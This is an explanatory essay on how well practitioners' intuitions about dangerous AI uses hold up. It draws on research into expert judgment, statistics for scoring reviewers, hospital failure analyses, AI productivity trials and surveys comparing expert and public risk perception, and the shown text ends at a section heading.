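# How reliable are practitioner intuitions about which AI uses are dangerous

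## What it means to judge an AI use dangerous, and how to score the judgment

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which uses need close checking and which can go ahead without it. That decision falls to practitioners, meaning people whose work includes building, buying, deploying or reviewing AI systems. Findings about how academic risk researchers, professional forecasters or members of the public judge dangerous AI may not apply to practitioners, because those groups do a different job.

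Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 practitioners at an industrial company with more than 100,000 employees. One participant was responsible for software that analyses live camera footage from trains for movement that looks like a fight. Another was responsible for a chatbot that helps staff find information about cybersecurity. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes to judge both proposals from a one-page description of each. The train software feels dangerous because it involves cameras, passengers and perhaps police, while the chatbot feels like office software. The reviewer therefore sends the train software for a full assessment and approves the chatbot without one.

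The reviewer may well be right about both. But the reviewer hasn't looked at any record of how similar systems behaved elsewhere, and would have trouble saying exactly what made the chatbot seem safe. "Intuition" here means a fast judgment like this one, whose grounds the person making it cannot fully state.

A judgment can be good even if the person making it can't explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but researchers who took them through specific cases found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein also point out, however, that a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Some definitions of intuition hide this problem. The psychologist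 Gerd Gigerenzer, quoted in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, defines intuition partly by the long experience behind it. Applying that definition to AI reviewers would assume that they have the right sort of experience, which is a large part of what we need to find out.

### Triage by use, and what it tries to prevent

The reviewer triaged the two proposals by use, which means deciding how much scrutiny a system needs based on what people will use it for. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes the same idea law. It deals with "specific uses of AI", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page, and sorts them into four levels of risk.

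The Act bans uses at the top level. The European Commission lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level is high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. From 2 December 2027, these must meet strict requirements before they reach the market, including risk assessment, activity logs and human oversight. The same requirements apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. A lower level covers chatbots and AI-generated content, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with something a machine made. Everything else, such as spam filters and video games, counts as minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no rules for it. The Commission puts the "vast majority" of AI systems now used in the EU at this level.

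The principle behind the levels is easy to grasp, but practitioners often have trouble applying them. A system's level depends heavily on what the provider intends it to do. Article 3 of the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. It uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. A model that drafts emails, writes code and answers medical questions has no single purpose by which to classify it. The Act covers such general-purpose models under separate rules, with further duties for providers of models whose capabilities or reach could create risks across the whole EU market.

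Triage is meant to prevent damage. A hazard is something that could cause damage, an incident is an event in which a hazard did cause damage or nearly did, and harm is the damage itself. For example, if the train software tends to mistake a rough hug for a punch, that tendency is a hazard. If guards drag two friends off a train because of such a mistake, that event is an incident, and the resulting sprained wrist and missed hospital appointment are the harm.

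Institutions disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserve "incident" for actual harm and classify near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures and abuses, counts near misses as incidents, but generally only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts as a near miss. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually does not qualify either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from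 General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but acknowledges that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers' intuitions can be reliable in two senses. Agreement is how often different reviewers give the same case the same rating, and accuracy is how well their ratings match what later happens. Agreement is much faster to measure. A researcher can give the same twenty proposals to thirty reviewers and have a result within a week, but to measure accuracy, the researcher has to wait for the outcomes.

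Raw agreement overstates how reliable judges are when most cases get the same answer. If two reviewers each flag 10% of proposals at random, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance (both flag 1% and both pass 81%). The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the most the judges could have gained over chance. If two reviewers who flag at that same rate agreed on 91% of cases, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

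When two reviewers disagree about whether a use will cause harm, one of them has to be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates must average at least 10%. Agreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate, because two people who trained together and read the same headlines can agree on every case and make all the same mistakes. Kahneman and Klein describe a version of this problem in research on expertise. Researchers who study professionals at work mostly identify experts by asking their peers, since few jobs record how well people perform. They therefore want some evidence that the consensus reflects successful performance. Such evidence is hard to get for reviewers of AI uses, partly because incident data has gaps.

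### Scoring a reviewer

When outcomes are known, every yes-or-no judgment falls into one of four categories. A hit is a harmful use that the reviewer flagged, and a miss is a harmful use that the reviewer let through. A false alarm is a harmless use that the reviewer flagged. The fourth category is harmless uses that the reviewer let through.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 proposed uses in a year, 20 of which later cause harm. The reviewer flags 100 uses, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones.

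| | Later caused harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 (hits) | 88 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 8 (misses) | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flagged 12 of the 20 dangerous uses, a hit rate of 60%, and 88 of the 980 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of about 9%. Only 12 of the 100 flags, or 12%, were right. Someone could make the same reviewer look good or bad by choosing which of these figures to report.

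The low share of correct flags comes mostly from the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, which is 2% here. Harmless uses outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. It is fairer to compare the reviewer with someone flagging 100 uses at random, who would catch 2 harmful ones on average, while this reviewer caught 12.

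Raw accuracy, the share of all judgments that were right, is the worst of these measures. The reviewer was right 904 times in 1,000, or 90.4%, but a colleague who never flags anything would be right 98% of the time while missing every dangerous use.

Percent correct is a misleading measure of forecasting skill when the event is rare, as meteorologists found in 1884. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reviews the forecasts of Sergeant John Finley, who stated twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. In 2,803 forecasts, Finley predicted tornadoes 100 times. He was right 28 times and missed 23 other tornadoes. He claimed to be 96.6% correct, but a critic named Gilbert answered that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Random forecasts in the same proportions would have caught only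 about 2 tornadoes, and Stephenson concludes that Finley had some real skill.

A reviewer of AI uses is harder to score than Finley was, for two reasons. The first is that a tornado forecast doesn't affect the tornado, but a flag on a risky system may lead the company to repair or drop it, which prevents the harm and makes a correct flag look like a false alarm. The table above avoids this problem only on the assumption that flagged uses went ahead and the extra scrutiny changed nothing. The second is that people mostly agree on what counts as a tornado, but agree less on what counts as a bad outcome from an AI use. Suppose another 30 of the 1,000 uses had near misses, 18 among the flagged uses and 12 among the rest. If near misses count as bad outcomes, the hit rate stays at 60% (30 of 50), but the share of flags that were correct rises from 12% to 30%, even though the reviewer's judgments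 are the same.

A yes or no also throws away information, since a reviewer may be nearly certain about one flag and half-hearted about the next. If reviewers state probabilities instead, two more measures become possible. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen: of all the uses to which a well-calibrated reviewer gives a 12% chance of harm, about 12% cause harm. The Brier score goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome,

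(1/n) × Σ (p − x)²,

where n is the number of cases, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Applied to the same 1,000 uses, it gives these results:

| Stated chance of harm | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for the flagged uses, 0% for the rest | 0.0960 |
| 0% for every use | 0.0200 |
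| 2% for every use | 0.0196 |
| 12% for the flagged uses, 0.9% for the rest | 0.0185 |

The top and bottom rows show a reviewer with the same sense of which uses are suspicious. In the top row, the reviewer treats suspicion as certainty and scores far worse than someone who never worries about any use. Assigning realistic probabilities to the same suspicions, as in the bottom row, gives the best score in the table. The row with 2% for every use is perfectly calibrated but useless for triage, because it gives no reason to look at one proposal before another. Its score is still only about 6% away from the best one. When harm is rare, even real skill changes the Brier score very little, so a low score is only informative when compared with the score from predicting the base rate for every use.

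### Three ways to miss a harm

The eight misses in the example look alike in the table, but harms get past organisations for different reasons. Three invented cases show how.

A public library buys a phone system that reads out reminders about overdue books. A reviewer checks that it gets names and dates right. The system then leaves a message on a shared answering machine, and a violent husband hears that his wife has borrowed a guide to leaving an abusive marriage. Nobody at the library had imagined this risk.

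A hospital team assesses software that turns doctors' dictation into letters. One member writes on the form that the software could drop the word "not". The team marks this as unlikely because doctors will read the letters before signing, and spends the rest of the meeting on data protection. Months later, a patient takes a drug that the doctor had advised against, which is the kind of harm that one member had foreseen and the team had discounted.

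A warehouse company wants software to plan its shifts before the Christmas rush. A reviewer objects in writing that its schedules leave forklift drivers too little rest. The head of operations overrules the objection and launches the software, and a tired driver crushes a colleague's foot.

Only the library and the hospital show a failure of judgment by the people who reviewed the system. The warehouse reviewer's judgment was a hit, but the same event becomes a miss if a researcher scores the company's decision instead. Anyone who reads only the news report of the accident could easily blame the wrong person's intuition. Unimagined risks are also worth separating from discounted ones, because a calibration test can't detect a harm the reviewer never thought of and so never gave a probability. It can detect a habit of discounting risks if the reviewer wrote the probabilities down.

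### Why counting harms is not enough

All the scores so far weight all harms equally, whereas Article 3 of the law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It also separates out "serious incidents," which include deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A reviewer with a respectable hit rate can still miss most of the damage. Suppose the reviewer's 12 hits and seven of the eight misses each involved €10,000 of damage, but the eighth miss was an accident that caused €5 million. The hit rate is still 60%, but the reviewer flagged only about 2% of the total damage. Stephenson, discussing tornadoes, points out that a miss usually does more damage than a false alarm, and that for catastrophic events the expected loss depends more on the hit rate than on the false alarm rate.

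This also changes which uses deserve a flag. If a full review costs €5,000 and reliably prevents the harm, it pays for itself whenever the probability of harm times the damage exceeds €5,000. For a use with a 12% chance of harm, the damage must exceed about €42,000, and for an unflagged use with a 0.9% chance, roughly €560,000. A use that seems safe can therefore still merit a review if its rare failure would kill someone, but a reviewer who considers only how likely harm is will pass it.

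Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook harms too small to notice one at a time. Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious incident includes a series of events, because smaller incidents may add up to a serious one. A shopping assistant that nudges a customer into wasting €3 would not trouble most reviewers. If it does so to two million customers, the loss is €6 million, more than the accident cost.

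## When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Someone who has reviewed AI proposals for five years will probably judge a new one more confidently than a beginner would. Whether they also judge it more accurately depends on what they could learn in those five years. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition served them well, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree about when experience makes intuition reliable, but found that they mostly agreed.

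Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer. Klein's fire commanders rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads, and carried it out unless they spotted a flaw.

For an expert's intuition to be reliable, the environment must have what Kahneman and Klein call validity, a stable relationship between cues and later events. A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs. Public information about a company is little help in predicting its share price, because the price already reflects it. The expert also needs a chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. The cues don't have to be perfect. Good poker players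 lose plenty of hands, but they get better at finding favourable bets. In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that such skill exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Kahneman had once trusted his own intuition without those conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed and tested candidates for officer training, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when there is little of it. This is a problem for anyone who judges an AI system from a one-page proposal, since a competent product team will write a coherent one.

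### Kind and wicked environments

Bad feedback can be worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) recounts his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where forecasters know a lot about how weather develops and have plenty of current data. One of his examples of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of his hunches came true because he was spreading the disease, and each success made him more confident in his intuition.

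Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained why researchers had reached such different verdicts on experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied cognition had looked at static subjects such as physics. Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed:

| Performance | Professions |
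|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

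Experts who judge well tend to work with predictable outcomes and stable material, and to get a lot of practice and useful feedback. Someone reviewing AI uses has to predict what customers, staff and sometimes criminals will do with a product that its maker keeps updating. The reviewer's position therefore seems closer to a personnel selector's than to a grain inspector's.

### Does AI triage meet the conditions?

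Applied to triage by use, the account gives an argument against relying on experienced reviewers:

1. Reviewers can learn to recognise dangerous uses only if the cues that go with harm stay stable.
2. They must find out, soon and clearly, which uses caused harm.
3. They must see outcomes for the uses they rejected as well as those they approved.
4. Most reviewers of AI uses lack at least one of these.
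5. So experience alone is no reason to trust their intuition.

Some cues are probably stable. Software that decides who gets a job or a hospital bed matters to the people concerned whatever the technology, and an irreversible decision is worse than a reversible one. But these cues mostly indicate how bad a harm would be. How likely it is depends more on what the system can do, which keeps changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure. METR's pilot experiment from the same month, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives an idea of the pace. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable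 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

A reviewer may have learned from early office chatbots that the worst likely outcome was a wrong answer. That lesson becomes dangerous when the next proposal is for a "chatbot" that can send emails and delete files. Only some of the cues reviewers learned from earlier systems are still reliable, and an experienced reviewer has no easy way to tell which.

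Feedback is a bigger problem. If 2% of uses cause harm, a reviewer who sees 50 proposals a year will see one harmful use a year on average, even if every proposal goes ahead. The harm may surface months later, in a complaint to another department. The reviewer gets quicker feedback on matters such as whether the lawyers agreed and whether the product launched on time. Kahneman and Klein describe the same pattern among finance professionals and intelligence analysts. They get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, which makes them confident, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous.

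However, reviewers can learn from more than their own cases. Fire commanders also learn by talking about fires and imagining them, and researchers turned the neonatal nurses' cues into a training programme for new nurses. A reviewer could likewise learn from other companies' failures if someone had recorded them and worked out which warning signs preceded them. The second premise is therefore truer of the profession as a whole than of each reviewer.

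The requirement that reviewers see what becomes of the uses they reject comes from Hogarth's point about biased feedback. A neonatal nurse who suspects an infection soon gets a blood test result, but when a company drops an AI project on a reviewer's advice, nobody finds out whether the advice was right. Personnel selectors and admissions officers also don't see how the people they turned away would have done.

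A reviewer can be very good or nearly useless at spotting dangerous uses without knowing which. In the earlier example of 1,000 uses, suppose the company drops all 100 uses the reviewer flags. The reviewer then sees 99.1% of the approved uses turn out fine, while a colleague who rejects 100 uses at random sees 98% turn out fine. The reviewer catches six times as many dangerous uses, but their experiences would be so similar that both could reasonably feel their judgment was working.

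The third premise is too strong as stated. A reviewer who follows up on approved uses can still learn from dangers they missed and become stricter where needed, but they can't learn where to relax. For example, someone who rejects every proposal involving cameras will never find out whether cameras were a good warning sign.

Even with these qualifications, the argument shows that reviewers' years in the job and their confidence are poor evidence that they are right. It doesn't show that they are usually wrong, because rules of thumb can work well without any special skill. The fourth premise also describes only how companies usually work, so a company that tracked outcomes carefully could be an exception.

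### Skill in patches

The best reply to the argument is that "AI reviewer" is too broad a category. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", with real skill at some of their tasks and little at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Some people who review AI uses may likewise bring skill from a job that gave them much better feedback.

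A fraud analyst at a bank gets feedback hundreds of times a year, both on missed fraud and on wrongly blocked payments. Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments within weeks, and honest customers call to complain when they are blocked. A content moderator whose decisions users can appeal is in a similar position. When either of them says that a proposed voice-cloning feature will appeal to scammers, a product reviewer who has never dealt with scammers should probably listen.

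Practitioners' skill at some tasks is a good reason not to dismiss all their intuitions, but those intuitions are harder to use because practitioners may not notice where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein report that auditors who are skilled with "hard" data, such as unpaid invoices, may do much worse with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud, in the same job. Similarly, a fraud analyst might be excellent at spotting scams but no better than anyone else at predicting whether a lonely teenager will come to depend on a companion chatbot. Kahneman and Klein differ in emphasis. Klein has in mind experts such as engineers and weather forecasters, who usually refuse to judge matters outside their field, whereas Kahneman has in mind professionals who carry their confidence from one task to another. An organisation would need to know which kind of expert it had on its review panel.

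### What two hospital teams foresaw

Hospital staff are a useful comparison because they often try to predict how a process will go wrong. One common method, failure mode and effects analysis, came from engineering. A team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number", which it uses to decide what to fix first.

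In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams analyse in parallel the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. The teams worked at two hospitals run by the same National Health Service trust in England. Each team had seven members, including senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and met four times for 90 minutes each.

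The teams described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. That is about a third of each list, though the figure is approximate because Shebl sometimes had to match one broad failure with several narrower ones. Shebl reports the overlap as 17%, dividing by the combined 100 entries, but identical lists would score only 50% on that measure.

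The teams gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 shared failures. For a dose given at the wrong time, one team's number was 100 and the other's was 576. The second team's total for the shared failures was nearly four times the first's. Multiplying the three scores exaggerates that gap, because a team that scores about 57% higher on each scale gets a product nearly four times as large. But harsher scoring alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because it would leave the failures in the same order, and the two teams' top-five lists had nothing in common.

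Each team's makeup seems to have affected its map. The team with four pharmacists included a pharmacy review twice, and the team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step. This fits the idea that expertise is patchy, since people saw the most detail in the parts of the process they knew.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the lists with the trust's own incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, which were the most commonly reported problem with these drugs but were on neither team's list.

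Shebl and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weak because incident databases capture very few incidents. One study they cite found that reporting systems detected only about 6% of the adverse events identified in a review of patient records. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. With so few incidents recorded, it is hard to say who was closer. But underreporting can't explain why the teams overlooked the missing doses, because those incidents were in the database.

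Two teams and one process are not much evidence. The teams also followed a slow group procedure, so the studies don't directly test snap judgments. But the team members had far more practice with their process than most AI reviewers have with a new product, and they had six hours. If they overlooked the most commonly reported problem, a reviewer with ten minutes and an unfamiliar system could easily do the same.

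### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, shows that people can misread even their own experience of AI. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

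Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers had logged their own working times, and those records contradicted their impression. But each programmer did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Only random assignment and pooled results made the comparison possible. Reviewers who reject a use similarly never see what would have happened if they had allowed it. The trial measured speed, so it offers no direct evidence about how well anyone judges danger.

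The slowdown has probably ended. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it broke down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, also with an interval that included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the experiment.

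By late 2026 the signs of a speed-up were much stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

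It is less clear that people have become better at judging their own gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, according to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The tools have improved so much that these estimates may well be closer to the truth than the 2025 programmers' estimates, but the respondents were still comparing work they had done with work they had only imagined doing.

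## How experts and the public see AI risks differently

Psychologists have compared how experts and laypeople judge risks since the 1970s, first for hazards such as nuclear power and more recently for AI. They have often found that the two groups differ, but have hardly ever checked which was right. A reviewer who has never learned which past approvals went wrong may still trust their own judgment over that of customers who object to a product, because the reviewer knows how the system works and the customers may know it mainly from films and headlines.

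### Why some hazards feel worse than others

Driving kills far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. To study such reactions in *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had people rate 30 activities and technologies on several scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Researchers call this the psychometric approach because it measures how people see hazards, much as a personality test measures people.

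Many of the scales overlap. For example, people who see a hazard as uncontrollable also tend to see it as catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, reduces overlapping scales to a few underlying dimensions, and in this line of research two of them account for much of laypeople's concern. One is dread, which combines a lack of control with the potential for fatal, large-scale harm. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new or hard to observe, or that scientists don't yet understand well. Nuclear power, for example, scores high on both dimensions.

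The software that watches train passengers for signs of a fight would probably score higher on dread and unfamiliarity than the cybersecurity chatbot, because passengers can't opt out of it or see how it classifies them. But neither score depends on how often the software is wrong, so a reviewer who is alarmed for these reasons has learned little about the probability of harm. The alarm can still be rational. Many people think a company owes more care to strangers it puts at risk than a climber owes to himself, and counting deaths can't show that this view is wrong.

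Estimates of how many people die from a given cause are easier to check. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. Participants generally gave higher numbers for more common causes, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also seemed to overestimate deaths from vivid causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and heart disease.

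The finding about vivid causes is now in dispute. Pachur re-examined it in *The perception of dramatic risks* and concluded that media coverage is biased but people's minds are not. The two patterns are easy to confuse because bunching alone would lead people to overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which are rare, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, which are common, just as a bias towards vivid causes would. Lichtenstein and colleagues did report the vividness effect among causes of similar frequency, so bunching can't explain all their evidence. Still, anyone who dismisses public fear of AI as a product of lurid news coverage is relying on the less certain of the two findings.

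### Are experts more accurate?

Laypeople misjudged those death tolls, and it seemed natural to assume that experts would do better. The main evidence came from a 1985 study in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked 15 experts and three lay groups to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with actual yearly deaths, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 for League of Women Voters members, 0.56 for members of a community service club and 0.50 for students.

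*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately, or even differently. Only one of those studies, from 1985, had scored both groups against real frequencies. Its 15 experts are very unlikely to have had special knowledge of everything on its list, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

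The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean something close to yearly deaths, while laypeople may also have considered whether a risk was voluntary or controllable. If so, the laypeople were answering a different question from the one the researchers scored them on. But the instructions did mention the risk of dying across US society, so this objection only weakens the result.

In later studies, experts including toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists mostly saw less risk than the public did, whereas the experts of 1985 had rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than the lay groups had. In one study, undergraduates' ratings of the political riskiness of countries closely matched those of professional analysts. Rowe and Wright also point out that social and demographic differences confounded the newer comparisons. Age, sex and education correlate with judgments of risk,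 so a gap between mostly male engineers and the general population may be due largely to those differences rather than to engineering expertise.

A fair test would ask experts and laypeople to estimate the same clearly defined quantity and compare their answers with a reliable record. The experts would judge hazards from their own field, in units they normally use, and the laypeople would resemble the experts in other respects. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) met several of these conditions by comparing life insurance underwriters with university students on potentially lethal events.

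The students and the underwriters both put the events in roughly the right order, but overestimated the probabilities. When they estimated probabilities directly, the students did no worse than the underwriters. The underwriters did better when participants compared events in pairs and judged how many times deadlier one was than the other. But both groups underestimated these ratios, much as the 1978 participants had bunched their estimates together.

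Underwriters' training may explain why the advantage was so modest. Trainers assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues, and a bad decision may come to light only when a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Junior underwriters therefore learn to agree with their seniors, but whether their judgments are accurate goes mostly unchecked. The same happens when a company trains new AI reviewers to reproduce its senior reviewers' ratings.

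None of this shows that experts are generally no better than laypeople. Only one of the nine studies scored accuracy, mostly because researchers hadn't tried to measure it. In their 2009 review, Wright and colleagues attribute experts' accuracy largely to good feedback, as Kahneman and Klein do, but add that experts must also pay attention to it. They cite a study of blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than laypeople on how often certain hands came up, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention.

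### Seventy-one AI futures

Researchers have good data on how experts and the public differ in their views of AI risks, but no comparable test of how accurate either group is. For the most detailed comparison, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 one-line scenarios about what AI might do within ten years. The analysis uses 1,100 members of the public, all from Germany, and 119 academic AI experts from several countries, though the abstract gives the public sample as 1,110. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

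Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely they were, how risky for the participant personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Both groups rated the scenarios as bad overall on average, the experts slightly (−4) and the public more clearly (−20).

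These averages hide a good deal of variation, as a selection of the scenarios shows:

| Within ten years | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 |
| AI determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 |
| AI decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 55 / 25 | 56 / 58 |
| AI favours certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 |
| AI writes news independently | 81 / 56 | 70 / 50 |
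| AI decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 |
| AI drives cars | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 |
| AI flies, takes off and lands aircraft | 45 / 25 | −13 / 37 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 |

On average, the experts worried less than the public, but this did not hold for many uses of AI. They were much less worried about machines taking over skilled technical work, such as flying or choosing a treatment, but more worried about AI that favours certain groups, writes the news or watches people in public. The two groups gave almost the same risk rating to AI in hiring, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, although the experts thought it far more likely to happen.

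The expert figures for individual scenarios are imprecise, because only about 25 experts rated each one (119 people times 15 ratings, divided by 71 scenarios). Their ratings varied so widely that an expert figure could easily be off by 20 points or more. That could explain the ten-point gap on criminal misuse, but the gap on aircraft is too large. More than half of the experts (62 of 119) also described their own knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than choosing either of the two higher levels.

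Experts and the public ranked the scenarios' likelihood in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.73), but the public's answers stayed closer to the middle. This tendency may explain part of the gap on human extinction. A public rating of −20 still means "probably not" and may reflect uncertainty more than a considered belief that extinction is a real possibility.

Brauner and colleagues also worked out how each group traded risk against benefit. They fitted a formula that predicts a person's overall verdict on AI from that person's average ratings, here on a scale from −1 to 1:

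Experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Benefit counted for more than risk in both groups, about three times as much among the experts and twice as much among the public. But the experts' more favorable average verdict on AI comes almost entirely from differences in how much risk and benefit the groups saw, not from the experts giving risk less relative weight. Putting the public's average ratings (0.35 for risk and −0.05 for benefit) into the formula for the experts' verdicts gives −0.20, the same as the public's own average verdict.

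Members of the public who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Earlier psychometric studies found the same tendency to treat useful technologies as safe. This is a bad habit for a reviewer, because a very useful product can also be very dangerous.

### Americans and AI researchers on what worries them

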